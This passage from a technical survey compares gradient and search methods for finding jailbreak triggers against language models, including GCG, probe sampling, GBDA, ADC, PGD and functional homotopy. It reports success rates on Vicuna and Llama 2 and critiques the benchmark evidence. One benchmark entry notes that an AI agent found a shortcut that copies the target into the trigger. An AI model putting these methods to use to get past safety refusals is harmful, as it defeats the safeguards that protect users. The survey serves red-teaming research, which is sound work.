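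Zhao and colleagues tested GCG and probe sampling with and without annealing on two models that are now long outdated. In the first two columns, each trigger was made for a single case, and each column covers 100 cases. The third column is for triggers made to work on many requests and tested on new ones. Success again means the response contained no refusal phrase.

| Model and method | Success on target strings | Success on single requests | Success on new requests | Seconds per step |
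|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% | 4.8 |
| Vicuna 7B, GCG with annealing | 89% | 98% | 94% | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, probe sampling | 91% | 100% | 98% | 2.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, probe sampling with annealing | 93% | 100% | 99% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 57% | 69% | 84% | 9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG with annealing | 55% | 68% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, probe sampling | 69% | 81% | 93% | 2.6 |
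| Llama 2 7B, probe sampling with annealing | 64% | 74% | 91% | 1.6 |

Adding annealing to GCG changed the success rate by at most four points in either direction, which could easily be chance with 100 cases. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that annealing left success about the same. Adding annealing to probe sampling lowered all three success rates on Llama 2 by two to seven points and made almost no difference on Vicuna.

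The effect on speed is much larger and harder to explain. On single requests with Llama 2, annealing reduced GCG's computation per step to a quarter. A Metropolis test can't produce this saving, because it runs after the search has computed the losses. The annealed version must have evaluated fewer candidates or saved work in some other way, but the paper gives neither its acceptance rule nor its schedule. Equal success with a quarter of the computation would be useful, but it would not show that accepting worse triggers had helped.

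Zhao and colleagues suggest that probe sampling succeeded more often than GCG because an imperfect draft model adds randomness to a greedy search. As evidence, they note that an intermediate amount of filtering worked best on a separate set of 100 cases. Success was 60% with the most filtering, which left the target model the fewest candidates to check, 85% at the intermediate setting they chose, and 79% with the least filtering.

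Another of their results contradicts this explanation. In one test, they enlarged the random sample to include the whole batch. The target model then scores every candidate and the search takes the one with the lowest loss, so the algorithm as published is the same as GCG and the draft model has no influence. The success rate was still 87%, compared with 66% for GCG on the same cases. The improvement over GCG must therefore have come largely from something other than the draft model's errors, perhaps a difference between the two implementations.

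## Schedules that harden the problem or restart the search

A search can also deal with local optima without accepting worse triggers. It can start on a softened or easier version of the problem and then make it harder, or it can abandon a bad run and start another. Many of these methods follow a schedule, and one has a temperature parameter, but the schedule usually controls something other than the amount of noise.

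### Gumbel noise and its temperature

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, searched for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Their method, GBDA, gives each position one logit $\theta_j$ for every token $j$. It adds an independent random number $g_j$ from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and applies a softmax with temperature $T$:

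$$w_j = \frac{e^{(\theta_j + g_j)/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\theta_v + g_v)/T}}$$

As in COLD, the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust the logits.

With Gumbel noise, the token with the largest $\theta_j + g_j$ is a random draw from the softmax probabilities. To see why, write $g_j = -\log E_j$, where $E_j$ is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with rate 1. The largest $\theta_j + g_j$ then belongs to the smallest $E_j e^{-\theta_j}$, which is a waiting time with rate $\lambda_j = e^{\theta_j}$. The probability that token $j$ has the shortest waiting time is

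$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_j e^{-\lambda_j t} \prod_{v \ne j} e^{-\lambda_v t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_v \lambda_v} = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_v e^{\theta_v}}$$

Dividing by $T$ changes how much larger the top token's weight is, but not which token is on top. If two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25%, the first gets the larger weight in 75% of draws at every temperature. In a draw where the first token leads by 1 before the division, its weight is 0.52 at $T = 10$, 0.73 at $T = 1$ and 0.99995 at $T = 0.1$.

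Lowering the Gumbel temperature turns mixtures into single tokens but leaves the choice of token as random as before. That choice becomes less random only when gradient descent increases the differences between the logits. A Langevin temperature instead divides the loss, so lowering it makes the search favor low-loss triggers more strongly.

A very low Gumbel temperature makes learning difficult because most draws provide almost no gradient and a few provide a very large one. The derivative of a weight $w$ with respect to its own logit is $w(1-w)/T$. For a token that leads by 1, this is 0.2 at $T = 1$ but only 0.0005 at $T = 0.1$, while an exact tie at $T = 0.1$ gives 2.5. This is one reason to start with a high temperature and lower it. Guo and colleagues give no such schedule, but others have annealed the temperature in GBDA.

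Sampling also discourages solutions that exist only between tokens. In the earlier example with two positions and tokens at 0 and 1, the continuous minimum at $x = y = 0.6$ had a loss of 0 but rounded to a poor trigger. If each position draws token 1 with probability 0.6, the average loss near zero temperature is 5.28, compared with 0.92 for the best triggers.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) object in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that Gumbel-softmax does not by itself push the logits towards a definite choice. This is true of the sampling, but the loss can push them that way. Near zero temperature, GBDA minimises the average loss over triggers, which is lowest when the best trigger has all the probability.

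### What a soft start changes

The grid of nine invented losses shows how mixtures affect a barrier. Suppose the loss of a mixture is the average loss of the triggers it could produce. The search is at AA and shifts a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability in both positions from A to C. The average loss is then

$$2 + 2.7\,\varepsilon - 4.2\,\varepsilon^2$$

The loss rises at first, so AA is still a local minimum. But the loss peaks at 2.43, so the barrier is at most 0.43 instead of 0.8.

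A search that starts with all three tokens equally likely avoids this barrier. In both positions, C has the lowest average loss, so gradient descent makes it more probable. As C becomes more probable in one position, choosing C in the other lowers the loss more, and the search ends at CC.

This averaging can also hide excellent triggers. With 15 positions and 32,000 tokens, the average for any one token covers $32{,}000^{14}$ triggers, so a single excellent trigger with poor neighbours has no noticeable effect on it. A soft start therefore favours tokens that work well in many combinations. A language model also processes a mixture as one unfamiliar embedding, so the resulting loss can differ from the average over triggers.

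### Hardening as the loss falls

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, let progress determine how quickly the problem hardens. Their method, ADC, gives each position a list of token weights that add up to 1. After each gradient step, it keeps only the $S$ largest weights and rescales them, where

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model predicts wrongly})$$

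With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is nearly 60,000, which exceeds a vocabulary of 32,000 and so imposes no limit. With five wrong tokens $S$ is 148, with one it is 2.7, and with none, each position keeps a single token. If the search gets worse, the limit loosens again, much as the selection temperature in T-GCG rises with the loss.

ADC uses little randomness. It draws its starting weights at random, and when $S$ is not a whole number, it randomly chooses which positions keep an extra token. For $S = 2.7$ and 20 positions, 14 keep three tokens and 6 keep two. Hu and colleagues also describe $S$ as the exponential of the loss, which would make $S$ fall more smoothly at the end than the formula based on wrong tokens, where it jumps from 2.7 to 1.

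They compared the adaptive limit with constant ones on two models. The figures are attack success rates on 520 requests.

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama 2, keeping the constraint either hard or soft for the whole run did not work well. The zero for three tokens probably arose because the search relied on mixtures that rounding destroyed. The experiment supports hardening the constraint during the run, but Hu and colleagues did not test a limit that falls at a fixed rate, so it does not show that the limit should depend on progress.

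### Hardening on a fixed schedule

Geisler and colleagues also optimise token weights, using projected gradient descent (PGD). After each step, PGD projects the weights onto the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A further projection limits how spread out the remaining weights $p_j$ can be, measured by the Gini index $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is zero when one token has all the weight.

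For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48. To lower it to 0.18, the projection moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, four times as far from an even split. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality for this step, so as written it would leave spread-out weights alone and soften sharp ones.

PGD tightens the limit linearly at first, then repeatedly along a cosine curve, resetting it at the start of each cycle. The learning rate follows the same kind of cycle. If the search goes too long without an improvement, PGD returns to the best trigger so far. Only the starting weights are random. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that adds randomness during the search, because its loss depends on responses sampled from the model at each step.

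On Vicuna 7B, adding the Gini projection lowered the average token-forcing loss from 0.085 to 0.078, but the standard errors were about 0.01, so the difference could easily be chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over GBDA to the relaxation. The ordinary projection already produces zeros, so it may do much of the hardening without a schedule.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of adding to them. If $G_j$ is the gradient for token $j$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update is

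$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\,e^{-\eta G_j}}{\sum_v p_v\,e^{-\eta G_v}}$$

The weights stay positive and add up to 1 without a separate projection. The form of the update also affects how easily a nearly discarded token can regain weight. With softmax logits, the gradient for a token's logit is proportional to the token's weight, so the logit of a token with a weight of one in a million hardly moves. Hu and colleagues avoid the softmax for this reason. Under the multiplicative update, the same token can catch up with a dominant one in about 140 steps if $\eta = 0.1$ and its gradient is lower than the dominant token's by 1. An additive update like those in ADC and PGD can restore even a weight of zero in one step.

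Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss to harden the weights, and the strength of both rises a hundredfold over the run on a fixed exponential schedule. One term is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which pushes the weights toward a single token. The other, as printed, rewards entropy, which spreads the weights out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sum of the two terms would be lowest when the largest weight is only 12%. But they report that the terms made the weights much sharper, so their code may use the opposite sign for the entropy.

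They randomize only the starting weights. They prove that the basic update converges to a point of zero gradient if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. That point can still be a poor local minimum, and the proof does not cover the Adam version they used in their experiments.

A constant pull towards the average token embedding can also make rounding easier, without hardening during the run. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise embeddings with this pull and round once at the end. The pull keeps the vectors in the region where most token embeddings lie, but does not favour any particular token.

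### Starting with an easier model

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) makes the search easier by changing the model. A homotopy is a continuous change from one problem to another. The search solves an easy problem first, then uses each solution as the starting point for a slightly harder one.

They motivate this with a proof that finding the best input to an arbitrary neural network is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z". A small network can compute 1 for each clause that its binary inputs satisfy and 0 for each of the others, then output minus the sum. With $k$ clauses, an input with an output of $-k$ exists only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A method that always finds the minimum could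 therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

The result concerns the worst case over all networks. It does not show that searching for a trigger on a particular trained model is hard, but it does mean that a method that works efficiently has to exploit some structure of the model. Wang and colleagues exploit the fact that a model's parameters are continuous even though its input is not:

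1. Train a copy of the model to be less safe, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Search for a trigger that works on a weakened checkpoint.
3. Use that trigger as the starting point on a checkpoint closer to the original model.
4. Continue until the trigger works on the original.

At each checkpoint, the search tries random token swaps and keeps those that lower the loss, so it never has to accept a higher loss on the current model. Suppose a weakened model changes the losses of the three triggers from 1, 3 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0. The search can then move from the first trigger to the third before the second trigger's loss rises back to 3. But if the weakened model gives losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, the search stays at the first trigger. The method needs neighbouring checkpoints to share good triggers. Triggers that worked on the original Llama models often failed on the weakened versions, so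 weakening a model can remove solutions as well as add them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 200 harmful requests, with a limit of 1,000 iterations, and used a separate model to judge success.

| Model | Random swaps | GCG | Random swaps with homotopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5% | 63.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 59.0% | 76.5% |

The paper reports an improvement of 20% to 30% over existing methods. In one table, the gain over GCG is 36 percentage points on Llama 2 and 17.5 on Llama 3. Another table gives GCG a 69.5% success rate on Llama 2, which would make that gain 30 points. On two less robust models, GCG already succeeded on 99.5% of requests, which left almost no room for improvement.

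To save time, homotopy skips some checkpoints and moves to a weaker one when an attempt fails. The iteration limit favours homotopy because it excludes the iterations spent on these failed attempts. The comparison therefore does not show how much homotopy gains for the same amount of computation, although the gap to plain random swaps is large.

A further test suggests that the easy starting point matters. For each model, Wang and colleagues took 25 requests on which GCG had failed but homotopy, starting from a heavily weakened checkpoint, had succeeded. When homotopy started from less weakened checkpoints, it succeeded on 13 of the 25 for Llama 2 and 6 of the 25 for Llama 3. Some decline was likely anyway, because they had chosen only requests on which homotopy succeeded from the heavily weakened checkpoint.

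### Several short runs or one long one

The simplest response to a bad run is to start again. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each run independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, at least one of ten runs succeeds 89% of the time. But ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, so they should be compared with a single run ten times as long. Let $F(n)$ be the chance that a run of $n$ steps fails. Then $K$ independent runs of $n$ steps are better than one run of $Kn$ steps if $F(n)^K < F(Kn)$.

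The answer depends on why runs fail. The following table compares three invented cases.

| Reason for failure | One run of 500 steps | Ten runs of 500 steps | One run of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high barrier that the search can cross at any time | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| A hopeless start in 80% of runs | 20% | 89% | 20% |
| A preparatory phase of 400 steps | 5% | 39% | 90% |

The first row uses the three triggers with the barrier raised to 5 and geometric cooling. Making the schedule ten times longer gives the search ten times as many chances to climb the barrier, the same number as ten restarts. In the second row, a run that starts badly fails whatever happens later. In the third, the search can succeed only after 400 steps, and then has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step. Ten short runs must each repeat those 400 steps, which take up most of the run.

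Under logarithmic cooling, restarts would do better in the first case, because extending a run adds only low-temperature steps, while each restart begins at a higher temperature.

The formula can be misleading when applied to a success rate averaged over many requests. Suppose half of the requests succeed in 50% of runs and the other half never do. The average success rate for one run is 25%, from which the formula gives 94% for ten runs. The true figure is about 50%, because restarts can't help with a request if every run fails for the same reason.

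ADC relies heavily on restarts. It runs 16 random starts in parallel and stops as soon as one succeeds. If the starts were independent and all requests equally difficult, each start would need a success rate of only about 18% to reach ADC's 96.2% on Llama 2. Hu and colleagues chose 16 starts so that the maximum compute would be slightly below that of one standard GCG run. This makes the comparison with GCG fair on compute, but it does not separate the benefit of hardening from that of many starts. None of the papers on ADC, PGD, exponentiated gradient descent or functional homotopy compares restarts with one long annealed run at equal compute.

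### Random changes after a stall

A full restart throws away the search's progress, but iterated local search, a standard method for discrete problems, keeps part of it. The search lowers the loss until it stalls, changes a few tokens at random, and then lowers the loss again. It keeps the new trigger if it is better than the old one, and otherwise returns to the old one.

In the grid of nine losses, a search stuck at AA reaches CC after any random change that replaces both tokens. If the change replaces only one token, two of the four possible changes lead back to AA and two lead to CC, provided the search always takes the best single swap.

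This method gets harder as more tokens have to change together, but unlike a Metropolis search, it is unaffected by the height of the barrier. Suppose escaping from a 15-token trigger requires new tokens in two particular positions, and 50 of the 32,000 tokens would work in each. Replacing the tokens in two random positions with random ones succeeds about once in 43 million attempts. If the search draws both tokens from shortlists of 256 that contain all 50, it succeeds about once in 2,750. At a local optimum, however, the gradient may rank these tokens low, because each of them alone raises the loss.

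The right size for a random change depends on how good the trigger already is. Changing five of 15 tokens at random replaces one useful token on average if the trigger has three, but four if it has 12. A search can therefore start with large changes and shrink them over the run, which resembles lowering a temperature. Even a one-token change can raise the loss a great deal, so the search keeps the old trigger and can return to it.

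When PGD stalls, it returns to its best trigger but adds no random change, so it uses only half of this method. The next attempt can still take a different path because the learning rate and the limit on mixing have changed by then.

### Momentum and unreliable gradients

Some searches fail because their gradients are misleading, and neither noise nor a restart fixes this. Wang and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens by trying every token in the vocabulary at four positions in each of 20 triggers. They compared the gradient's ranking with the true one on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, while random rankings scored about 0.5.

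Momentum combines the current gradient $g$ with earlier ones:

$$m' = \mu m + g$$

The search then moves along $m'$ instead of $g$. At $\mu = 0.99$, a steady gradient adds up to 100 times its size, while independent errors partly cancel and so shrink by a factor of about 14 relative to the steady part. At $\mu = 0.9$, the factor is about 4.

Momentum helps only if the trigger keeps changing, because recomputing the gradient at the same trigger gives the same error. The useful part of the gradient must also change more slowly than the error.

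ADC's results depend strongly on momentum. Without it, the success rate on Llama 2 was 4.0%, compared with 96.2% at $\mu = 0.99$. On Vicuna, the rates were 11.9% and 92.3%. Part of the difference could reflect larger steps, since momentum adds up the gradients. But the success rate on Llama 2 was still 83.8% when Hu and colleagues used $\mu = 0.99$ with a learning rate one hundredth as large, which under the formula above gives the same movement for a steady gradient as the run without momentum.

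Momentum may help ADC by averaging out errors, which is close to the explanation Hu and colleagues favour. It may also help because ADC discards small weights after every step. Without momentum, a token whose weight grows too slowly to survive this cut starts from zero each time. Momentum accumulates the token's earlier gradients, so a single larger step can eventually raise its weight enough to be kept.

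Momentum can also carry a moving search over a small rise in the loss. It helps much less once the search has settled at a local minimum, because the gradient there is zero and the accumulated momentum decays.

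## What controlled comparisons and tests with a known answer show

Most of the experiments described so far come from papers that introduce a method, and each paper uses its own models, budgets and measures of success. *Claudini* and the TROPT benchmark allow fairer comparisons because they run many methods under the same compute limit. Other tests use cases that are known to have a solution, so a search that finds nothing has failed.

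### Random targets under one compute limit

*Claudini* implemented 33 published methods and ran them on the random-target task, with ten target tokens and a 15-token trigger, on five open models. Every run had a budget of $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. For each token, a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per model parameter and a backward pass about four. For a model with seven billion parameters and an input of 25 tokens, the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes, or 555 steps of GCG with 512 candidates, which is close to the 500 steps of the original GCG runs.

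The table shows average losses on targets that were not used to develop the agents' algorithms. The first row gives the loss per token of a model that assigns the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. This loss equals the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
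| I-GCG with LSGM | 2.15 | 4.38 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 1.78 | 5.04 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 1.88 | 6.04 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 7.12 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 0.27 | 4.25 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 8.62 | 4.47 |
| T-GCG | 6.02 | 13.56 | 9.69 | 8.87 | 11.63 | 9.95 |
| COLD-Attack | 18.14 | 24.88 | 14.61 | 13.08 | 18.11 | 17.77 |

COLD-Attack, the only method of the 33 that uses Langevin noise, came last. T-GCG, which adds random choice to GCG, did worse than plain GCG on every model, by 4.0 to 8.5. The best published method, I-GCG with LSGM, is a version of GCG that weakens part of the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers. TAO-Attack's way of ranking swaps, which separates direction from distance, was almost as good, averaging 3.26. Both methods change which swaps the search tries, without relying on annealed noise.

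Comparing these figures with uniform guessing makes sense only if they are averages per target token. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum over the target, but its pseudocode for one of the agents' algorithms takes the mean, and the results table does not specify which it uses. The size of the numbers suggests a mean, because sums would imply that the weakest methods did implausibly well on arbitrary tokens. If the figures were sums, even COLD-Attack would have raised the typical probability of each random token to about 17%, and a simple hill climb that keeps random edits that help, which averaged 15.7, would have raised it to about 21%.

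If the reported losses are means over target tokens, GCG's average loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% per token, and T-GCG's to about 1 in 21,000. Under the same assumption, T-GCG did barely better than uniform guessing on Qwen and Llama 2.

A loss above the uniform level does not show that the search raised it. Language models normally concentrate their probability on a small number of plausible tokens, so a random token gets much less than an equal share. Suppose a model with Qwen's vocabulary gives 99% of the probability to 1,000 likely tokens and spreads the rest evenly. Each remaining token then has a loss of 16.5, compared with 11.9 under uniform guessing. COLD-Attack's results are in the range expected if its final triggers had little effect on the target.

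### Why the low rankings do not settle the question of noise

To compare the methods purely as optimisers, the researchers removed the parts of each that serve only jailbreaking or fluency. From COLD-Attack, they removed the fluency term and the term that discourages refusals, leaving only Langevin dynamics on the token-forcing loss. *Claudini* warns that a low rank does not show that a method is weak at the task it was designed for.

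Removing loss terms can also make the noise schedule unsuitable, because the temperature relative to the loss depends on the weight of the token-forcing term. *Claudini* gives the original weight as 0.1, whereas the COLD-Attack paper uses 100. With the same noise levels and step size, the temperature relative to the loss is 1,000 times higher at a weight of 0.1 than at 100. The benchmark's description doesn't give the noise levels or the weight used after the changes, so the temperature may have been far from a useful value.

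Rounding is another possible cause. COLD-Attack normally limits each final token to those with high probability in context under the language model. Without a fluency term, the search does not favour such tokens, so if the benchmark kept the limit, rounding may have discarded most of what the search had found. Relaxation alone does not explain the result, because PGD and ADC also optimise continuous vectors and tied with GCG.

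T-GCG's schedule may not have suited the benchmark's longer runs. The original T-GCG runs lasted 200 steps, over which the token temperature falls to about 0.000003. With the same batch of 100 candidates, the benchmark's budget allows nearly 2,800 steps on a seven-billion-parameter model. Under the published schedule, the token draw would have been nearly deterministic for more than nine-tenths of such a run. If the implementation allows repeated draws, the search would then have had at most 15 different candidates per step, one for each position. This could explain much of the gap to GCG, but the benchmark's description does not say which settings it used.

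Tuning could have corrected such problems. The researchers chose the 25 methods with the lowest average losses and gave each one 100 trials with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. They then evaluated the 12 best tuned methods on new targets. COLD-Attack ranked last, so it was not tuned. They probably tuned T-GCG, given its rank, but it is not among the 12. If they did, its absence is further evidence against it, though no published figure shows how far tuning closed the gap.

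Tuning greatly improved some other methods and made others much worse. It lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26 but raised ADC's from 4.47 to 6.03. Optuna had tuned the settings only on Qwen, where ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24. On Llama 2, the same method's loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89. Good settings for one model can therefore be bad for another. The same risk applies to a temperature schedule, since barriers and gradients also differ between models.

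### Escape mechanisms in the agents' own algorithms

The agents' random-target run includes a closer comparison, because many of their algorithms start from ADC and differ in a few components. The table lists training losses on Qwen 2.5 7B and the number of settings the agents tried for each algorithm.

| Change to ADC | Settings tried | Best training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss and rescaled gradients | 47 | 0.116 |
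| Random changes after a stall | 22 | 0.369 |
| Random changes after a stall, starting from the best state so far | 6 | 0.899 |
| Replacing the worst parallel run with a copy of the best | 1 | 1.573 |
| Summed loss alone | 4 | 9.113 |
| Straight-through estimator with cosine temperature annealing | 1 | 11.900 |

The best relaxation used neither random changes nor temperature annealing. The agents added random changes late in the run, after further tuning had stopped helping, and none of the 28 versions that used them reached a loss as low as 0.116. This is weak evidence against random changes, because there were only five training targets, the best algorithm's losses varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and that algorithm had more than twice as many attempts as either version with random changes.

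The annealed version failed, with a loss practically equal to that of uniform guessing. But the agents tried only one setting, and they introduced a straight-through estimator at the same time. The estimator runs the model on discrete tokens but computes the gradient as if they were mixtures, so it could have caused the failure by itself. One bad result is also weak evidence about an untuned component. Summing the loss gave a poor 9.1 on its own, yet it became part of the best algorithm after the agents combined it with rescaled gradients. Lowering the temperature in such a relaxation usually just sharpens the mixtures, as in GBDA.

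On new targets, the best algorithm had an average loss of 1.85 over the five models, well below that of any published method. On Llama 2, however, its loss was 4.49, worse than the 4.15 for untuned GCG.

### Momentum, sampling and random gradients

Ben-Tov and Sharif used their toolbox to compare 14 optimisers on four newer models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. Each optimiser ran on 15 requests with three random seeds per model and had a compute budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly the compute used by one original GCG run on these models. The target was a natural sentence that begins a compliant reply. For every run, they ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss reached, with 1 as the best rank.

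The last column of the table shows how many steps each method can take with the compute used by one GCG step, assuming a gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes.

| Optimiser | How it differs from GCG | Candidates per step | Average rank | Steps per GCG step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Altered candidate sampling | 128 | About 3 | 4 |
| MAC | Momentum in the gradient | 256 | About 3.5 | 2 |
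| GCG | | 512 | About 4.5 | 1 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | 32 | About 5 | 16 |

A difference in average rank must be at least 1.48 to be statistically significant in this test. PAL was significantly better than GCG, while MAC's lead over GCG and GCG's lead over RAL could be due to chance. HotFlip, which follows the gradient without checking the loss, was significantly worse than every other method.

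RAL differs from GCG in more than the gradient, so its result does not show that the gradient is useless. RAL is a variant of PAL, and the gap of about two ranks between them is significant. This suggests that the gradient helps when the rest of the method is similar, although PAL also evaluates four times as many candidates per step. RAL may keep up with GCG mainly because each of its steps takes so little compute.

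Suppose one in 50 random swaps improves the trigger. A batch of 32 contains an improving swap 48% of the time, so 16 such batches produce between seven and eight improving steps on average. A single batch of 512 tests the same number of swaps but produces at most one improving step, though probably a larger one. Later in the search, only one in 1,000 random swaps may help. Sixteen small batches then produce about 0.5 improving steps and one large batch about 0.4, so small batches have lost most of their advantage. If a gradient then made improving swaps five times as common among the candidates, small batches would produce nearly five times as many improving steps.

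These results bear on whether searches stall because of local optima or poor proposals. A search that takes only improving steps cannot leave a true local optimum, however well it chooses single swaps. Momentum and altered sampling can help only by finding improving swaps that GCG misses, or by leading the search to a better optimum. Such modest changes move a method up the ranking, which suggests that some of GCG's remaining loss comes from missed swaps. A direct test would continue stalled GCG runs with PAL's proposals and count how often a single swap still lowers the loss. Neither benchmark reports such a test.

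Noise may also have contributed to PAL's success, since a smaller batch makes greedy selection more random. An experiment would have to vary the batch size and the choice of candidates independently to separate this effect from that of the number of steps. Combining PAL's sampling with MAC's momentum gave the lowest average rank, 3.26, but this was not significantly better than either original method.

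The benchmark has no Langevin method or annealed acceptance rule, and Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GBDA without lowering its temperature. The closest thing to a noise schedule is in a gradient-free random search that changes blocks of tokens, shortens the blocks over the run, and restarts after 50 steps without progress. RAL does none of this and ranked higher. GBDA and PEZ were also well behind the leading methods.

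The ranking was almost the same at a third of the budget. At a thirtieth of the budget, PAL was already first, but the order of the other methods agreed only moderately with their final order. PAL, MAC and GCG were again the top three on a different task, which was to find text that a search engine's embedding model places close to certain queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared their GCG with another implementation of the same algorithm, using the same settings. Over 45 paired runs, their version had an average loss of 0.597, compared with 0.633 for the other, and did better in 25 runs. Since two implementations of the same algorithm can split the runs almost evenly, a small advantage for a noisy search over a noiseless one means little without many paired runs.

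### Searching for an answer that exists

The random-target task has good solutions because the trigger is long enough to contain the target. Within eight attempts, one agent in *Claudini*, GPT-5.5, found that it could copy the target into the starting trigger. This shortcut gave an average loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison because it does not improve the search, but it shows that a loss this low is possible. GCG's loss of 7.62 on the same model therefore reflects a failure of the search, not a limit of the model. The agents' best search algorithms came close to the shortcut's loss without using it, averaging about 0.25 on new targets.

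Another way to guarantee that each target has a solution is to try every possible trigger in a small case and keep only the targets for which one works. An experimenter can then check how often a faster method also finds a solution. With one free token and a vocabulary of 32,000, brute force takes 32,000 evaluations, an eighth of an ordinary GCG run. With two free tokens, there are about a billion triggers, and trying them all would take about 3,600 times the budget of a *Claudini* run on a seven-billion-parameter model. Brute force can therefore test a method only on very short triggers, where there may be few barriers that require changing several tokens at once.

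Longer tests are possible if the experimenter chooses the input first. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on random inputs of one to ten tokens, recorded the output, and tested whether several search methods could recover the input. In the main test, each method receives the model's logits (the scores behind its next-token probabilities) for one output token. The loss measures the distance between a guessed input's logits and the recorded ones. It is zero for the true input and should be higher for every other input, because different inputs practically never produce identical logits.

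In the harder version, a method gets only 25 tokens of output text. The test used 10,000 inputs and TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories.

| Method | Inputs recovered from logits | Inputs recovered from text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PIA | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Skapars and colleagues gave GCG and ARCA about the same worst-case computing time as their own method, SODA. Every case has a solution, so the 88% of cases with logits that GCG missed were failures of its search. The low figures for text are harder to interpret because several inputs can lead to the same text, so a method may find an input that produces the text exactly and still miss the original one.

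The test is also harder than a search for adversarial text because only one input counts as correct, while a trigger search can succeed with any trigger that works, and there may be a great many. It is easier in that the full logits supply about 50,000 numbers to match, while the token-forcing loss depends only on the probabilities of a few chosen tokens. GCG's 11.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of its success rate in other settings.

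SODA optimises token weights with a modified Adam optimiser and adds no noise to its steps. It uses decay and periodic resets to reduce the influence of earlier steps. After each step it multiplies all its logits by 0.9, so a token's logit halves in about seven steps unless further gradient updates sustain it. It also resets Adam's running averages to zero every 50 steps and starts again from random logits every 1,500 steps. SODA recovered only 20.0% of the inputs without the decay and 44.2% without the periodic resets.

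The resets also change the size of the steps. Adam normally corrects its averages for having started at zero, but SODA leaves this correction out. With its settings, and for a steady gradient, the step size $n$ steps after a reset is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{\sqrt{1 - 0.995^n}}$$

times the normal size. This factor starts at 1.4, peaks at about 3.0 after 12 steps, and is still 2.1 when the next reset comes. Restoring the correction removes these larger steps even though the resets remain, and it lowered SODA's success rate to 45.5%, almost the same as removing the resets. The benefit may therefore come mostly from regular bursts of larger steps. That would make the resets similar to a cyclical step-size schedule, though the experiment does not include a version with constantly larger steps.

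None of the methods in this test uses annealed noise, so the results do not show whether it would help. They do show that a search can escape bad solutions effectively by other means, and that gradients can be highly informative with a suitable loss. SODA recovered 13.6% of the ten-token inputs within 100,000 steps, although there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs.

### What a failed search says about a model

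Success depended strongly on input length and on the model. The next table shows SODA's results with the best settings Skapars and colleagues found for each model.

| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

SODA failed in every case with ten-token inputs on Qwen, although every case had a solution. Someone who did not know that a solution existed might have concluded that no input could produce the recorded outputs.

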